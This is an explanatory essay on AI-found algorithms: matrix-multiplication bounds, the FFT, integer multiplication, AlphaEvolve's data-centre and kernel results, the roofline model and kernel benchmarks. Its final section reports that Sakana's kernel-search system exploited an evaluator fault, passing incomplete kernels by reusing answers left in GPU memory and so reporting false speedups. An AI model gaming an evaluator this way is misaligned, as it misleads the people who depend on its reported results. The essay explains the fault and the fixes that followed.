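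AlphaTensor searches for products by playing a single-player game with a neural network developed from DeepMind's Go program (Quanta Magazine, 2022). The board is a three-dimensional table, called a tensor, that records which pairs of entries contribute to which entry of the result. On each move, AlphaTensor chooses one product, such as (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*), and subtracts that product's contributions from the table. The game ends when the table contains only zeros, and the number of moves is the number of products.

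AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary code search system, looked for the products indirectly, by rewriting a program that starts from random numbers and adjusts them until they form a correct method. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the search made 15 successive changes to this program, including changes to its starting values and its measure of error. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve's programs matched the best known number of products for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14.

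Abraham Waksman published a method with 46 products in 1970, so news reports were too broad when they called AlphaEvolve's 48-product method the first improvement since 1969. Waksman's method assumes that *xy* = *yx*, so it works for ordinary numbers but not for blocks, and can't be applied recursively. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon converted AlphaEvolve's method, which required complex numbers, into one that uses only fractions.

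Lower exponents than 2.79 had existed for decades. The record methods started from an identity that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1990, and each improvement required solving a large numerical optimisation problem. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design a better optimiser for this problem, and in August 2026 they lowered the record from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

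### From 2.371 to 9/4

A few weeks later an internal OpenAI model used a different approach, starting from polynomial multiplication. In late September it proved that the exponent is below 2.258, and on 2 October OpenAI released its proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The 9/4 bound's improvement on the August record was about 750 times as large as the improvement AlphaEvolve had helped to find.

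The proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct one. It used a theory of Strassen's that compares calculations using numerical measures of their difficulty, and it covered only complex numbers. Researchers outside OpenAI soon reworked it. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the argument and extends it to every field, meaning every number system that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. That includes the binary arithmetic in which AlphaTensor found its 47 products. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) extends the bound to methods that use only whole-number coefficients.

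*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) also proved the bound for every field and showed that this kind of argument can't go below 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave actual algorithms within a month of the original proof.

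### Pass's construction

Pass gradually turns large matrices into long polynomials with small matrices as coefficients, because long polynomials take little computation to multiply. A polynomial such as 2 + 3*z* + *z*² can be treated as a list of coefficients, here of length 3. Multiplying every coefficient in one list of length *L* by every coefficient in another takes *L*² multiplications, but 2*L* − 1 are enough to find the product of the two polynomials. The shorter method evaluates both polynomials at 2*L* − 1 points, multiplies the pairs of values and then interpolates, which means finding the polynomial that passes through the results.

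**Packing products together.** Suppose that the task is to multiply one polynomial *A* by each of *c* + 1 others, *P*₁ to *P*_(*c*+1). Pass forms only *c* combinations,

*E*_*j* = *P*_*j* − *zP*_(*j*+1),

and multiplies *A* by each of them. Multiplying a polynomial by *z* moves all its coefficients one place along the list. He moves each product one place further than the one before and adds them up. Everything in between cancels:

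*AE*₁ + *zAE*₂ + … + *z*^(*c*−1)*AE*_*c* = *AP*₁ − *z*^*c* *AP*_(*c*+1).

If *c* is large enough, the two remaining terms occupy different places in the list, so *AP*₁ can be read off. Subtracting it from *AE*₁ leaves *zAP*₂, and the other products follow in the same way. This gives *c* + 1 products from *c* multiplications by *A*. But each *E* is one coefficient longer than each *P*, so the scheme at best takes as much work as computing the products separately.

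For a somewhat larger *c*, a stretch of zeros separates the two remaining terms, and Pass fills this gap with part of another product. He multiplies another polynomial *Q* by a small quantity ε and adds one coefficient of ε*Q* to the last place of each *E*, without making any *E* longer. The sum then also contains ε*AQ*. Some coefficients of ε*AQ* fall in the gap, and dividing them by ε gives the corresponding coefficients of *AQ* exactly. The rest add an error proportional to ε to the other products. A technique that Dario Bini published in 1980 removes this error at the end by interpolation.

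The scheme now gives *c* + 2 outputs for *c* multiplications. If *A* and the *P*s have length 10 and *c* is 30, computing the 32 outputs separately takes 19 ordinary multiplications each, or 608 in all. The 30 combined products take 20 each, or 600 in all.

This saves only 1.3%, but the saving compounds if the polynomials have several variables. Pass packs the products in one variable, then packs the results in the next. With *c* = 4 and two variables, 16 products give 36 outputs. Only 26 of these have the right form for the process to continue, because some outputs contain all the coefficients of a product and others only the middle ones. With 2*d* variables, *c*^(2*d*) products give at least (*c* + 2)^(2*d*)/(*d* + 1) usable outputs. The saving grows exponentially with *d*, so it outweighs the division by *d* + 1.

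**Allowing different left factors.** So far, every output shares the left factor *A*. To handle *w* different left factors, Pass finds a polynomial in a new variable that equals the first factor at 1, the second at 2 and so on. At each value there is only one left factor, so the packing works. Repeating it at 2*w* − 1 values and interpolating recovers all the products, with slightly less than twice the computation.

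At this stage, each right factor is a row of *w* columns. Pass assigns the columns to points very close together, such as 1, 1 + ε and 1 + 2ε, where the left factor hardly changes. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent he used throughout the work, suggested this encoding. Packing then reduces the number of columns from *w* to *c*^(2*d*).

The three dimensions of a matrix product are the number of rows in the first matrix, the number of columns in the second, and the dimension they share. The packing shrinks one of these, and exchanging the roles of the inputs and output gives versions that shrink the other two. Pass combines all three versions into a round that makes the matrices smaller and the polynomials longer, then repeats the round until the matrices have a fixed size.

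For large *d*, each round shrinks the side of the matrix by a factor of about (1 + 2/*c*)^(4*d*) and increases the work by about (1 + 3/(*c* − 1))^(6*d*). The exponent is the logarithm of the second number divided by the logarithm of the first, so it can come as close as desired to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

The exponent is 2.367 with *c* = 10, which is below the August record, and 2.261 with *c* = 100. As *c* grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. The 2 in the formula comes from the two extra outputs, and the 3 comes from how much longer the polynomials must be to make room for them.

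Enough rounds produce a fixed recipe that can be applied recursively, like Strassen's, but for *v*-by-*v* matrices instead of 2-by-2 ones. An AI system called Aristotle formalised the result in Lean in a single run, with about 3,600 lines of code. OpenAI's own formal proof of the 9/4 bound has about 20,700 lines, though these include general-purpose material.

### Why the exponent can't be lower

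A product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices has *n*² entries, so the exponent must be at least 2. Many researchers thought that it was exactly 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions about this were based on "a sense of how the world should be". Little evidence contradicted an exponent of 2, since the best lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5*n*², improved only the constant in front of *n*².

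Pass noted in October that better packings of the same general kind would bring the exponent as close to 2 as desired. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4 over every field, so no such packings exist.

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument, which is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some algorithm has an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin.
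2. Take a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. It consists of small components that each handle at most three bits. One way to build it is to sort the words so that any duplicates end up next to each other.
3. Use the supposed algorithm to compress the network into a cheaper one of the same type, then compress that one too, and so on.
4. A separate theorem states that the cost of such a network, per bit of input, can't fall below a fixed power of the word length. Enough rounds of compression would break this limit, so the supposed algorithm can't exist.

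The 9/4 comes from the geometry of the compression. The proof assigns each tensor a value that behaves like a distance between the locations of its shared indices. Matrix multiplication has three shared indices, which form a triangle, and the critical arrangement is a tripod with three equal arms.

OpenAI's proof that the exponent is 9/4 also has a Lean version. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt it independently and ran it through two separate proof checkers.

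The theorem about lists of words is important in its own right. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), it contains the first lower bound of its kind for Boolean circuits, the standard model of digital logic, that grows faster than the length of the input. Two outside mathematicians pointed this out after OpenAI had missed it.

Maier suggests that decades of work stalled near 2.37 because of the exponent's true value. That can't be the whole explanation, since 2.37 is well above 2.25. The older approach also had its own limits. Researchers proved in 2014 that one standard way of using the Coppersmith–Winograd identity could never get below 2.3725.

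The lower bound also applies to matrices of a specific size. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For 4-by-4 matrices that comes to 12, far below the 48 that AlphaEvolve's method uses. Bläser's bound is stronger for matrices with up to roughly 600 rows, so the new theorem does little to show how much further small cases can improve.

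### Exponents and running times

Suppose Strassen's method takes *C* × *n*^2.807 steps and a new method takes *D* × *n*^2.25, where *C* and *D* are constant factors. The new method is faster only if *D*/*C* is below *n*^0.557.

| Rows | *n*³ | *n*^2.807 | *n*^2.25 | Largest *D*/*C* at which the new method wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 264 million | 5.6 million | 47 |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | 170 billion | 1 billion | 170 |
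| 100,000 | 1,000 trillion | 109 trillion | 178 billion | 612 |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 32 trillion | 2,209 |

A method with a constant 170 times as large as Strassen's would therefore break even with Strassen's only for matrices with 10,000 rows. If the constant were 10²⁰ times as large as Strassen's, the break-even size would be about 10³⁶ rows.

Pass describes his algorithm as "galactic", the usual word for a method that is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. The inequalities in his proof imply that, to beat even Strassen's exponent, the fixed recipe has to work on matrices with more than 10²⁰⁰ rows, whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The recursion can't divide a smaller matrix into that many blocks, so it can't carry out even its first step on any matrix used in practice.

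The constants are large because each round of the proof loses a factor of 64 to bookkeeping, and the packing must use very many variables before its saving makes up for that loss. A less wasteful construction may exist. Nobody has found a practical method that is much better than today's, but the theorem does not rule one out. At 10,000 rows, the lower bound is 500 million multiplications, about 340 times fewer than Strassen's method uses.

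AlphaEvolve's 48-product method is small enough to run, but applying it once saves only one of the 49 products that Strassen's method needs, or about 2%. Extra additions and memory traffic can easily cancel that saving. For the same reason, programmers who use Strassen's method usually stop the recursion after a few levels and multiply the remaining blocks with a tuned library that uses the school method.

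### The Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform converts *n* samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of the *n* frequencies that make it up. Computing each frequency separately takes about *n*² steps. The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits the samples into those at even and odd positions, transforms each half in the same way and combines the results. Each round of combining takes a number of steps proportional to *n*, and the samples can be halved log₂ *n* times, so the total is proportional to *n* log *n*.

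In early October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that takes slightly fewer steps than the FFT for very large *n*. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, wrote that it beats the FFT "in some VERY theoretical sense". On 24 November OpenAI proved that the minimum number of steps grows roughly as *n* × √(log *n*), give or take a factor smaller than any fixed power of log *n* (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). This means that a method that fast exists and that no method can be substantially faster. Someone outside OpenAI has rebuilt and rechecked the theorem's Lean proof.

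The result applies to linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two existing values. The weights can be any numbers, and the step count doesn't include the work of storing them accurately. Real computers round numbers and have to fetch them from memory, so the step count is only a rough guide to running time.

The gain would be modest even if the constant did not increase. For a million samples, log₂ *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method would be at most 4.5 times faster. A tenfold gain would require 2¹⁰⁰ samples, or about 10³⁰. The FFT's constant is small after 60 years of tuning, so a new method's constant could be five times larger, which would cancel the gain for a million samples.

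### Multiplying large integers

The fastest ways to multiply large integers are also based on the Fourier transform. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026), an essay on the blog of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, works through 1234 × 5678. The first step is to multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other and add the products that belong in the same column, without carrying. The column totals are 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying the tens then gives 7,006,652.

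Computing the column totals directly takes about *n*² steps for numbers with *n* digits. The faster method applies a Fourier transform to both lists of digits, multiplies the transformed lists entry by entry, and transforms the result back. This gives the same totals, and the transforms now take most of the steps.

Arnold Schönhage and Strassen conjectured in 1971 that *n* log *n* steps were enough to multiply two *n*-digit integers. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2021) confirmed this with a method that is also galactic. According to Henry (2025), the method becomes advantageous at a size of 2^(1729^12), a number with more than 10³⁸ digits.

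Most experts expected *n* log *n* to be the limit for integer multiplication. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model found a method that takes *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε) steps for some small positive ε. David Harvey (2026) examines the result in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, a note dated 20 October, and calls the bound plausible. He writes that it surprised him because, unlike most of the other remarkable results in OpenAI's release, it had not been expected to be true.

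The saving over *n* log *n* is a factor of (log *n*)^ε, which grows extremely slowly. If ε were 0.01, the factor for numbers with a billion bits would be about 1.035, so a constant more than 3.5% larger would cancel the saving. The essay on Buterin's blog calls this algorithm galactic, along with most of the other algorithms that AI systems found in the same period.

### Linear programming

Linear programming means finding the best value of a linear quantity, such as the cost of a delivery plan, subject to linear constraints, such as the capacity of each lorry. Companies use it to plan production, transport and staffing. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, is usually fast in practice, but its common variants can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems. Later methods guarantee polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power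 of the input's size. But that size includes the number of digits in the data, so writing the same constraints with longer numbers raises this limit.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning one with a limit on its arithmetic steps that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. This settled the decades-old question of whether such an algorithm exists, which the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts calls one of the two big open problems in her field.

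The new guarantee applies to the worst case. Commercial solvers already handle problems with millions of variables, and they are fast because they exploit the structure of typical problems. An algorithm with a better guarantee could still be slower than these solvers on every problem that companies need to solve.

### Proofs and scored searches

AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve both improved a number that a computer could check quickly. To test a 48-product method for 4-by-4 matrices, the evaluator only has to expand the formulas and compare them with the right answer. Candidates that fail can still get partial credit, as in STOKE. This approach suits small algorithms and numerical optimisation, and the resulting program is ready to run.

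Such an evaluator could not have found Pass's recipe, because the smallest example that beats Strassen's exponent is far too large to write down. A proof describes the whole family of recipes at once and shows that each is correct without running it. A search that scores programs also could not have produced the lower bound, because however many algorithms it tests, it cannot rule out a faster one that it has not tried.

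OpenAI's models reached these results by writing proofs, but the work still resembled a large search. 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's collection of results, says the company gave its models about 4,000 research questions. The collection held 730 manuscripts in late November, and the selected results had used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time each. The models had formalised about 42% of the main results. OpenAI withdrew three of the unformalised manuscripts in October after someone found a sign error, so checking matters as much here as in a search for faster programs.

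A proof checker can reject a wrong argument, but it does not measure whether the resulting algorithm is useful. The models had to prove how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, and they were not penalised for large constant factors. None of the new methods for multiplying matrices, transforming signals or multiplying integers has made a working program faster. AlphaEvolve was more useful when its evaluator timed programs on the machines that would run them.

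## Data-centre code and GPU kernels

Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up the programs that run its data centres and train its Gemini models. Some of these programs are kernels, each of which carries out one heavy operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU) or AI chip. Training a large model runs the same few kernels an enormous number of times, so even a gain of a few percent can save a lot of money. Engineers can also estimate a kernel's maximum speed from the hardware.

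### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. FunSearch used a language model to rewrite a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. It used millions of model outputs per search and gained nothing from larger models. According to Google DeepMind's white paper on AlphaEvolve, the newer system can rewrite hundreds of lines in any programming language and test each version for hours on many chips. It needs only thousands of outputs and benefits from stronger models.

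An engineer starts with a complete program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes the evaluator. The marked parts can be crude at first, such as functions that always return the same number.

AlphaEvolve then picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The prompt can also include equations, research papers or instructions that a language model has suggested. In the white paper's example, the programs train an image classifier. The prompt contains a parent whose classifier is 86.2% accurate, an earlier program that reached 79.6%, and a request for a new idea.

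The model replies with edits, each containing a piece of the existing code and its replacement. In the illustration, the model expands the network from three blocks to six and changes the training method to one that discourages large parameters. In the 2025 version of AlphaEvolve, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many suggestions quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally added a better one.

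AlphaEvolve applies the edits and sends the new program to the evaluator. The first tests are small, so that most faulty programs fail before they reach a longer one. A full evaluation can take about 100 hours of computing time, spread over many machines. The evaluator can also return several scores, which often helps even when the engineer cares about only one. Google DeepMind suggests this is because programs with different strengths give the model more varied examples.

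AlphaEvolve adds the new program and its scores to the database. If it kept only the highest scorer, it would soon be proposing small variations on a single program, so the database uses two older methods to keep its programs varied. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that one method sorts programs by features such as length or complexity and keeps the best of each kind. The other keeps several separate populations, called islands, which exchange programs only occasionally. A mediocre program can therefore survive long enough for AlphaEvolve to develop it into a good one.

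Google DeepMind tested how much these parts mattered by switching them off on two mathematical tasks. Results got worse when AlphaEvolve always started again from the first program, and when the prompts lacked background information. When searching for matrix multiplication methods, AlphaEvolve also did worse with only a small language model.

### Google's production results

Google's data centres use a program called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle, so poor assignments strand resources. AlphaEvolve turned Borg's existing rule for ranking machines into a short formula. If a job would take a fraction *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

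−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score.

The sum *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula gives higher scores to machines on which the job would use the same fraction of the free cores as of the free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 5 cores and 64 gigabytes free, they are 0.8 and 0.25, and the score is about −4.6. Borg chooses the first machine. On the second, the job would have left one core free and 48 gigabytes of memory that few other jobs could use.

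Google tested the formula in a simulator, on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and then deployed it across its data centres. It recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so a bad version could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and on many details of the chip. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the tile size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one, timing each candidate on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. It used half of a set of real matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half for a final test. The new rule made the kernel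 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days, compared with several months of engineering work.

At 1.23 times its old speed, the kernel takes about 81% of its old time, a saving of 19%. If that saving shortened the whole training run by 1%, then by Amdahl's law the kernel must have taken up roughly 5% of the run. Even an infinitely fast version would therefore have cut training time by only about 5%, and a second 23% speedup would cut it by another 0.8%.

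AlphaEvolve also edited the code for FlashAttention, a fast method for computing attention, the operation that relates each word to the others in a language model. A compiler had already optimised this code, and it was in a form that engineers rarely edit. The kernel became up to 32.5% faster, according to Google DeepMind's launch announcement, and the steps before and after it became 15% faster. Both figures are for a single configuration, used to run a trained model on GPUs. The evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs.

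AlphaEvolve's first contribution to chip design was a smaller improvement, removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Google included the change in a forthcoming TPU. But according to the white paper, the software that turns such designs into hardware had independently made the same simplification, so the change probably made little difference to the finished chip.

### Google's 2026 update

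By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to an update from Google DeepMind. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that one of AlphaEvolve's circuits was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for choosing which data to discard from a cache, a job that had previously taken people months. In Spanner, a Google database, it found a new rule for reorganising stored data that reduced the data written per request by 20%. It also suggested compiler optimisations that cut the storage software takes up by nearly 9%.

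Google now also sells the system. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), a post that Google later updated, dates the system's general release to July 2026. Some customers have reported larger gains than Google's own. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made its models of the forces between atoms about four times faster. The update doesn't describe how well tuned the customers' original programs were, and Gemini's training code had probably received far more expert attention than most of them.

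Customers also have to supply the evaluator, which is the hardest part. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* describes it as the customer's responsibility, while the service provides the language models, the database and the prompts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

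Kohli and Vahdat refer to "self-improving algorithms" in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*. The Gemini kernel fits that description best, since Gemini proposed code that made its own training faster. But a training run that ends 1% sooner produces the same model, so the model improves only if Google uses the saved time for more training or research.

### New ideas, tuning and prior knowledge

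A higher score may come from a new method or from adjusting the numbers in an old one, and the answer may already have been in the language model's training data. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations using open systems that resemble AlphaEvolve, mostly on mathematical puzzles and programming contests.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 searches by four such systems, each lasting 100 steps. A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and its labels agreed well with those of human reviewers. The most common type changed numerical settings, such as a step size or the number of attempts. Other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds were about 1.6 times as high for edits that changed a program's overall structure or made it more efficient, and 3.6 times as high for edits that called an outside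 software library. The last group contained only 104 edits, but the result suggests that knowledge of existing tools is an important part of what a language model contributes to these searches.

Tuning numerical settings explained much of the progress late in a search. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of searches on mathematical problems and adjusted only these settings, using a standard optimisation method with 24 trials. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best one that the full search found. In the most extreme case, tuning reached a score of 0.886, while the full search reached only 0.521. The earlier edits still mattered because they produced the programs that the researchers tuned.

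The searches also repeated themselves. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted from an ancestor of the same program, typically about five steps earlier.

If a model already contains most of the knowledge it needs, an elaborate search should add little. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this by comparing two much simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system. The first asks a model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The second shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores, and asks for new ones. Each method had $20 to spend on each of nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's white paper. The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second on six. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve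 run per problem, so luck may have decided some of the close results.

People also supplied much of the knowledge. One puzzle is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt includes expert advice on this puzzle. The system reached its published result in all three runs with the advice, but in only one of three without it. On another problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

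Other comparisons show that the design of the search does affect results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open system, on six of nine problems with equal budgets. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its system, EvoTrias, with five other set-ups. When all six used a model called GLM-5.2, their average results on the circle puzzle ranged from 2.543 to 2.635. With the stronger Opus 5, all of them reached 2.636. On a signal-filtering task with more room for improvement, scores still varied with Opus 5, from 0.69 to 0.83.

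The search mattered more on a large program. Ai and colleagues had a coding agent improve part of OR-Tools, Google's open-source optimisation software of about 680,000 lines, and ranked each version against the original on 300 problems. The agent improved the score by 4.6% when it worked alone for 50 rounds, and by 13.2% when EvoTrias chose which versions to build on and which lessons to pass along. The best way to change this particular program is unlikely to be in a model's training data, whereas a good answer to a well-known puzzle may be.

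A model's initial ability also only partly predicts how well it searches. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks. Models that gave similar answers at first often finished with very different scores. The successful models made frequent small improvements, though this is partly true by definition, since such improvements produce the final score. Unusual proposals did not predict success. The study used older models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may behave differently.

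### The roofline model

However good the search, a kernel can't run faster than its chip allows. The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, estimates the limit from two properties of the chip. A kernel has to perform arithmetic and to move data to and from the main memory. A good kernel does both at once, so the slower of the two determines its speed:

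attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second, and operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic the kernel does for each byte it moves.

NVIDIA's B200 GPU can perform 2.25 quadrillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and its memory delivers about 8 trillion bytes per second. A kernel therefore needs to perform about 281 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory to keep the arithmetic units fully busy, and with fewer it has to wait for data.

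Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the school method takes about 2*n*³ operations, counting additions. Each 16-bit number takes two bytes, so reading both matrices and writing the result moves at least 6*n*² bytes. That makes at most *n*/3 operations per byte, and the multiplication can reach the chip's peak speed once the matrices have about 844 rows.

| Operation on 16-bit numbers | Operations per byte | Attainable speed (trillion operations per second) | Share of peak |
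|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two long lists | 0.17 | 1.3 | 0.06% |
| Multiplying a large matrix by one list of numbers | 1 | 8 | 0.4% |
| Multiplying two matrices with 256 rows | 85 | 683 | 30% |
| Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows | 1,365 | 2,250 | 100% |

The second row resembles a language model writing text for a single user. For every new word, the chip reads each parameter from memory and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. Better code can't raise the limit this puts on speed. A company can instead use each read for many users at once, or reduce the amount of data read by storing each parameter in fewer bits.

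The calculation assumes that the kernel moves each number only once, but many programs move numbers more often. Suppose a program multiplies a long list of numbers by a constant, adds another constant and replaces negative results with zero. If each step is a separate kernel, each one reads the whole list from memory and writes it back. A single kernel that performs all three steps reads and writes the list once, so it can be up to three times faster. Engineers call this fusion, and it is one of the main ways to speed up work limited by memory speed.

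Some kernels already run close to the hardware's limit. *AutoKernel* (2026) notes that FlashAttention-3, which human experts wrote, runs at 85% of the peak speed of NVIDIA's H100, so no rewrite that does the same arithmetic can make it more than 1.18 times faster on that chip. The FlashAttention code that AlphaEvolve made about 1.32 times faster must have started further from its own limit, at no more than about 76% of it.

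The roofline model leaves out other parts of the chip, so the real ceiling may be lower. Attention also requires exponentials, which a separate unit computes. NVIDIA doubled the speed of matrix multiplication in the B200's generation but did not speed up that unit as much, so exponentials became a bottleneck. FlashAttention-4 gets around this by approximating some exponentials with polynomials, which other units on the chip can compute.

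### KernelBench and the best kernels of 2026

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the standard test of how well language models write kernels. It has 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, ranging from single operations to complete networks. For each task, a model has to write faster GPU code. The main measure, fast_*p*, is the percentage of kernels that give correct results and run more than *p* times as fast as the PyTorch version.

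By 2026 some systems appeared to have almost solved KernelBench. AutoKernel reports, in its summary of other work, that CUDA Agent, which was trained by reinforcement learning, beat PyTorch's own compiler on every task in the first two levels and on 92% of those in the third.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that KernelBench's comparison was too generous. Recent NVIDIA chips have special units for matrix multiplication, and one line of code tells PyTorch to use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers, with a small loss of precision. KernelBench left this setting off, so a model could appear to achieve a large speedup just by using the special units. With the setting on and stricter tests of correctness, the average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

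The roofline model helps to explain this. PyTorch uses an NVIDIA library for matrix multiplication that experts have tuned for years, so there is little left to gain. Most of the real speedups came from fusion, on tasks limited by memory bandwidth. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of all tasks. When the researchers switched to 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the special units automatically, GPT-5.5 averaged a speedup of 1.63 on tasks that chain several operations. The models also had to write each kernel without feedback on the speed of their earlier attempts, and systems that can test and revise their code do better.

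One such system is KernelSeek, which *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) used to write FlashAttention kernels for two generations of NVIDIA chips. It started from slow, general versions, and its kernel for the newer generation, Blackwell, has about 10,200 lines. The paper reports that the finished kernels were 1.10 times as fast as the best available alternatives on the older chips and 1.07 times as fast on Blackwell. These gains are small, but the alternatives were among the most carefully tuned programs in AI. NVIDIA's own library was still faster in some important cases on Blackwell, including generating text for many users at once.

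Less familiar operations offer more room for improvement. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes an entry to a kernel-writing contest for the B200 GPU, whose kernels ran 1.12 to 29.68 times as fast as an open-source library's on five tasks. The largest gains came from reorganising the work to suit the chip. People helped by choosing reference material and interpreting measurements, and agents that worked entirely alone produced slower kernels. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), by contrast, general coding agents wrote, debugged and tuned all the contest's kernels without any handwritten GPU code, though they had reusable optimisation advice.

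### Faults in the evaluator

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary code search for kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. Sakana reported that the system made common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. Other programmers soon tested the published kernels and found that one with a reported 150-fold speedup was about three times slower than PyTorch.

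The fault was that the evaluator ran the PyTorch version first and left the correct answer in the GPU's memory. The new kernel could then be given the same memory for its output. A kernel that did only part of the calculation could then pass, because the rest of the answer was already there. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited this fault and others, and said that it would revise its results. Running the new kernel first, or overwriting the memory before each test, prevents this exploit.

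Researchers have since made the tests stricter. Sakana's team built a tougher benchmark, robust-kbench, which also has language models check the code. KernelBench's developers released a new version with larger inputs and more varied random numbers. *The FM Agent* (2025) cut the permitted numerical error from 0.01 to 0.0001 and timed each kernel 128 times instead of 10, after a longer warm-up.

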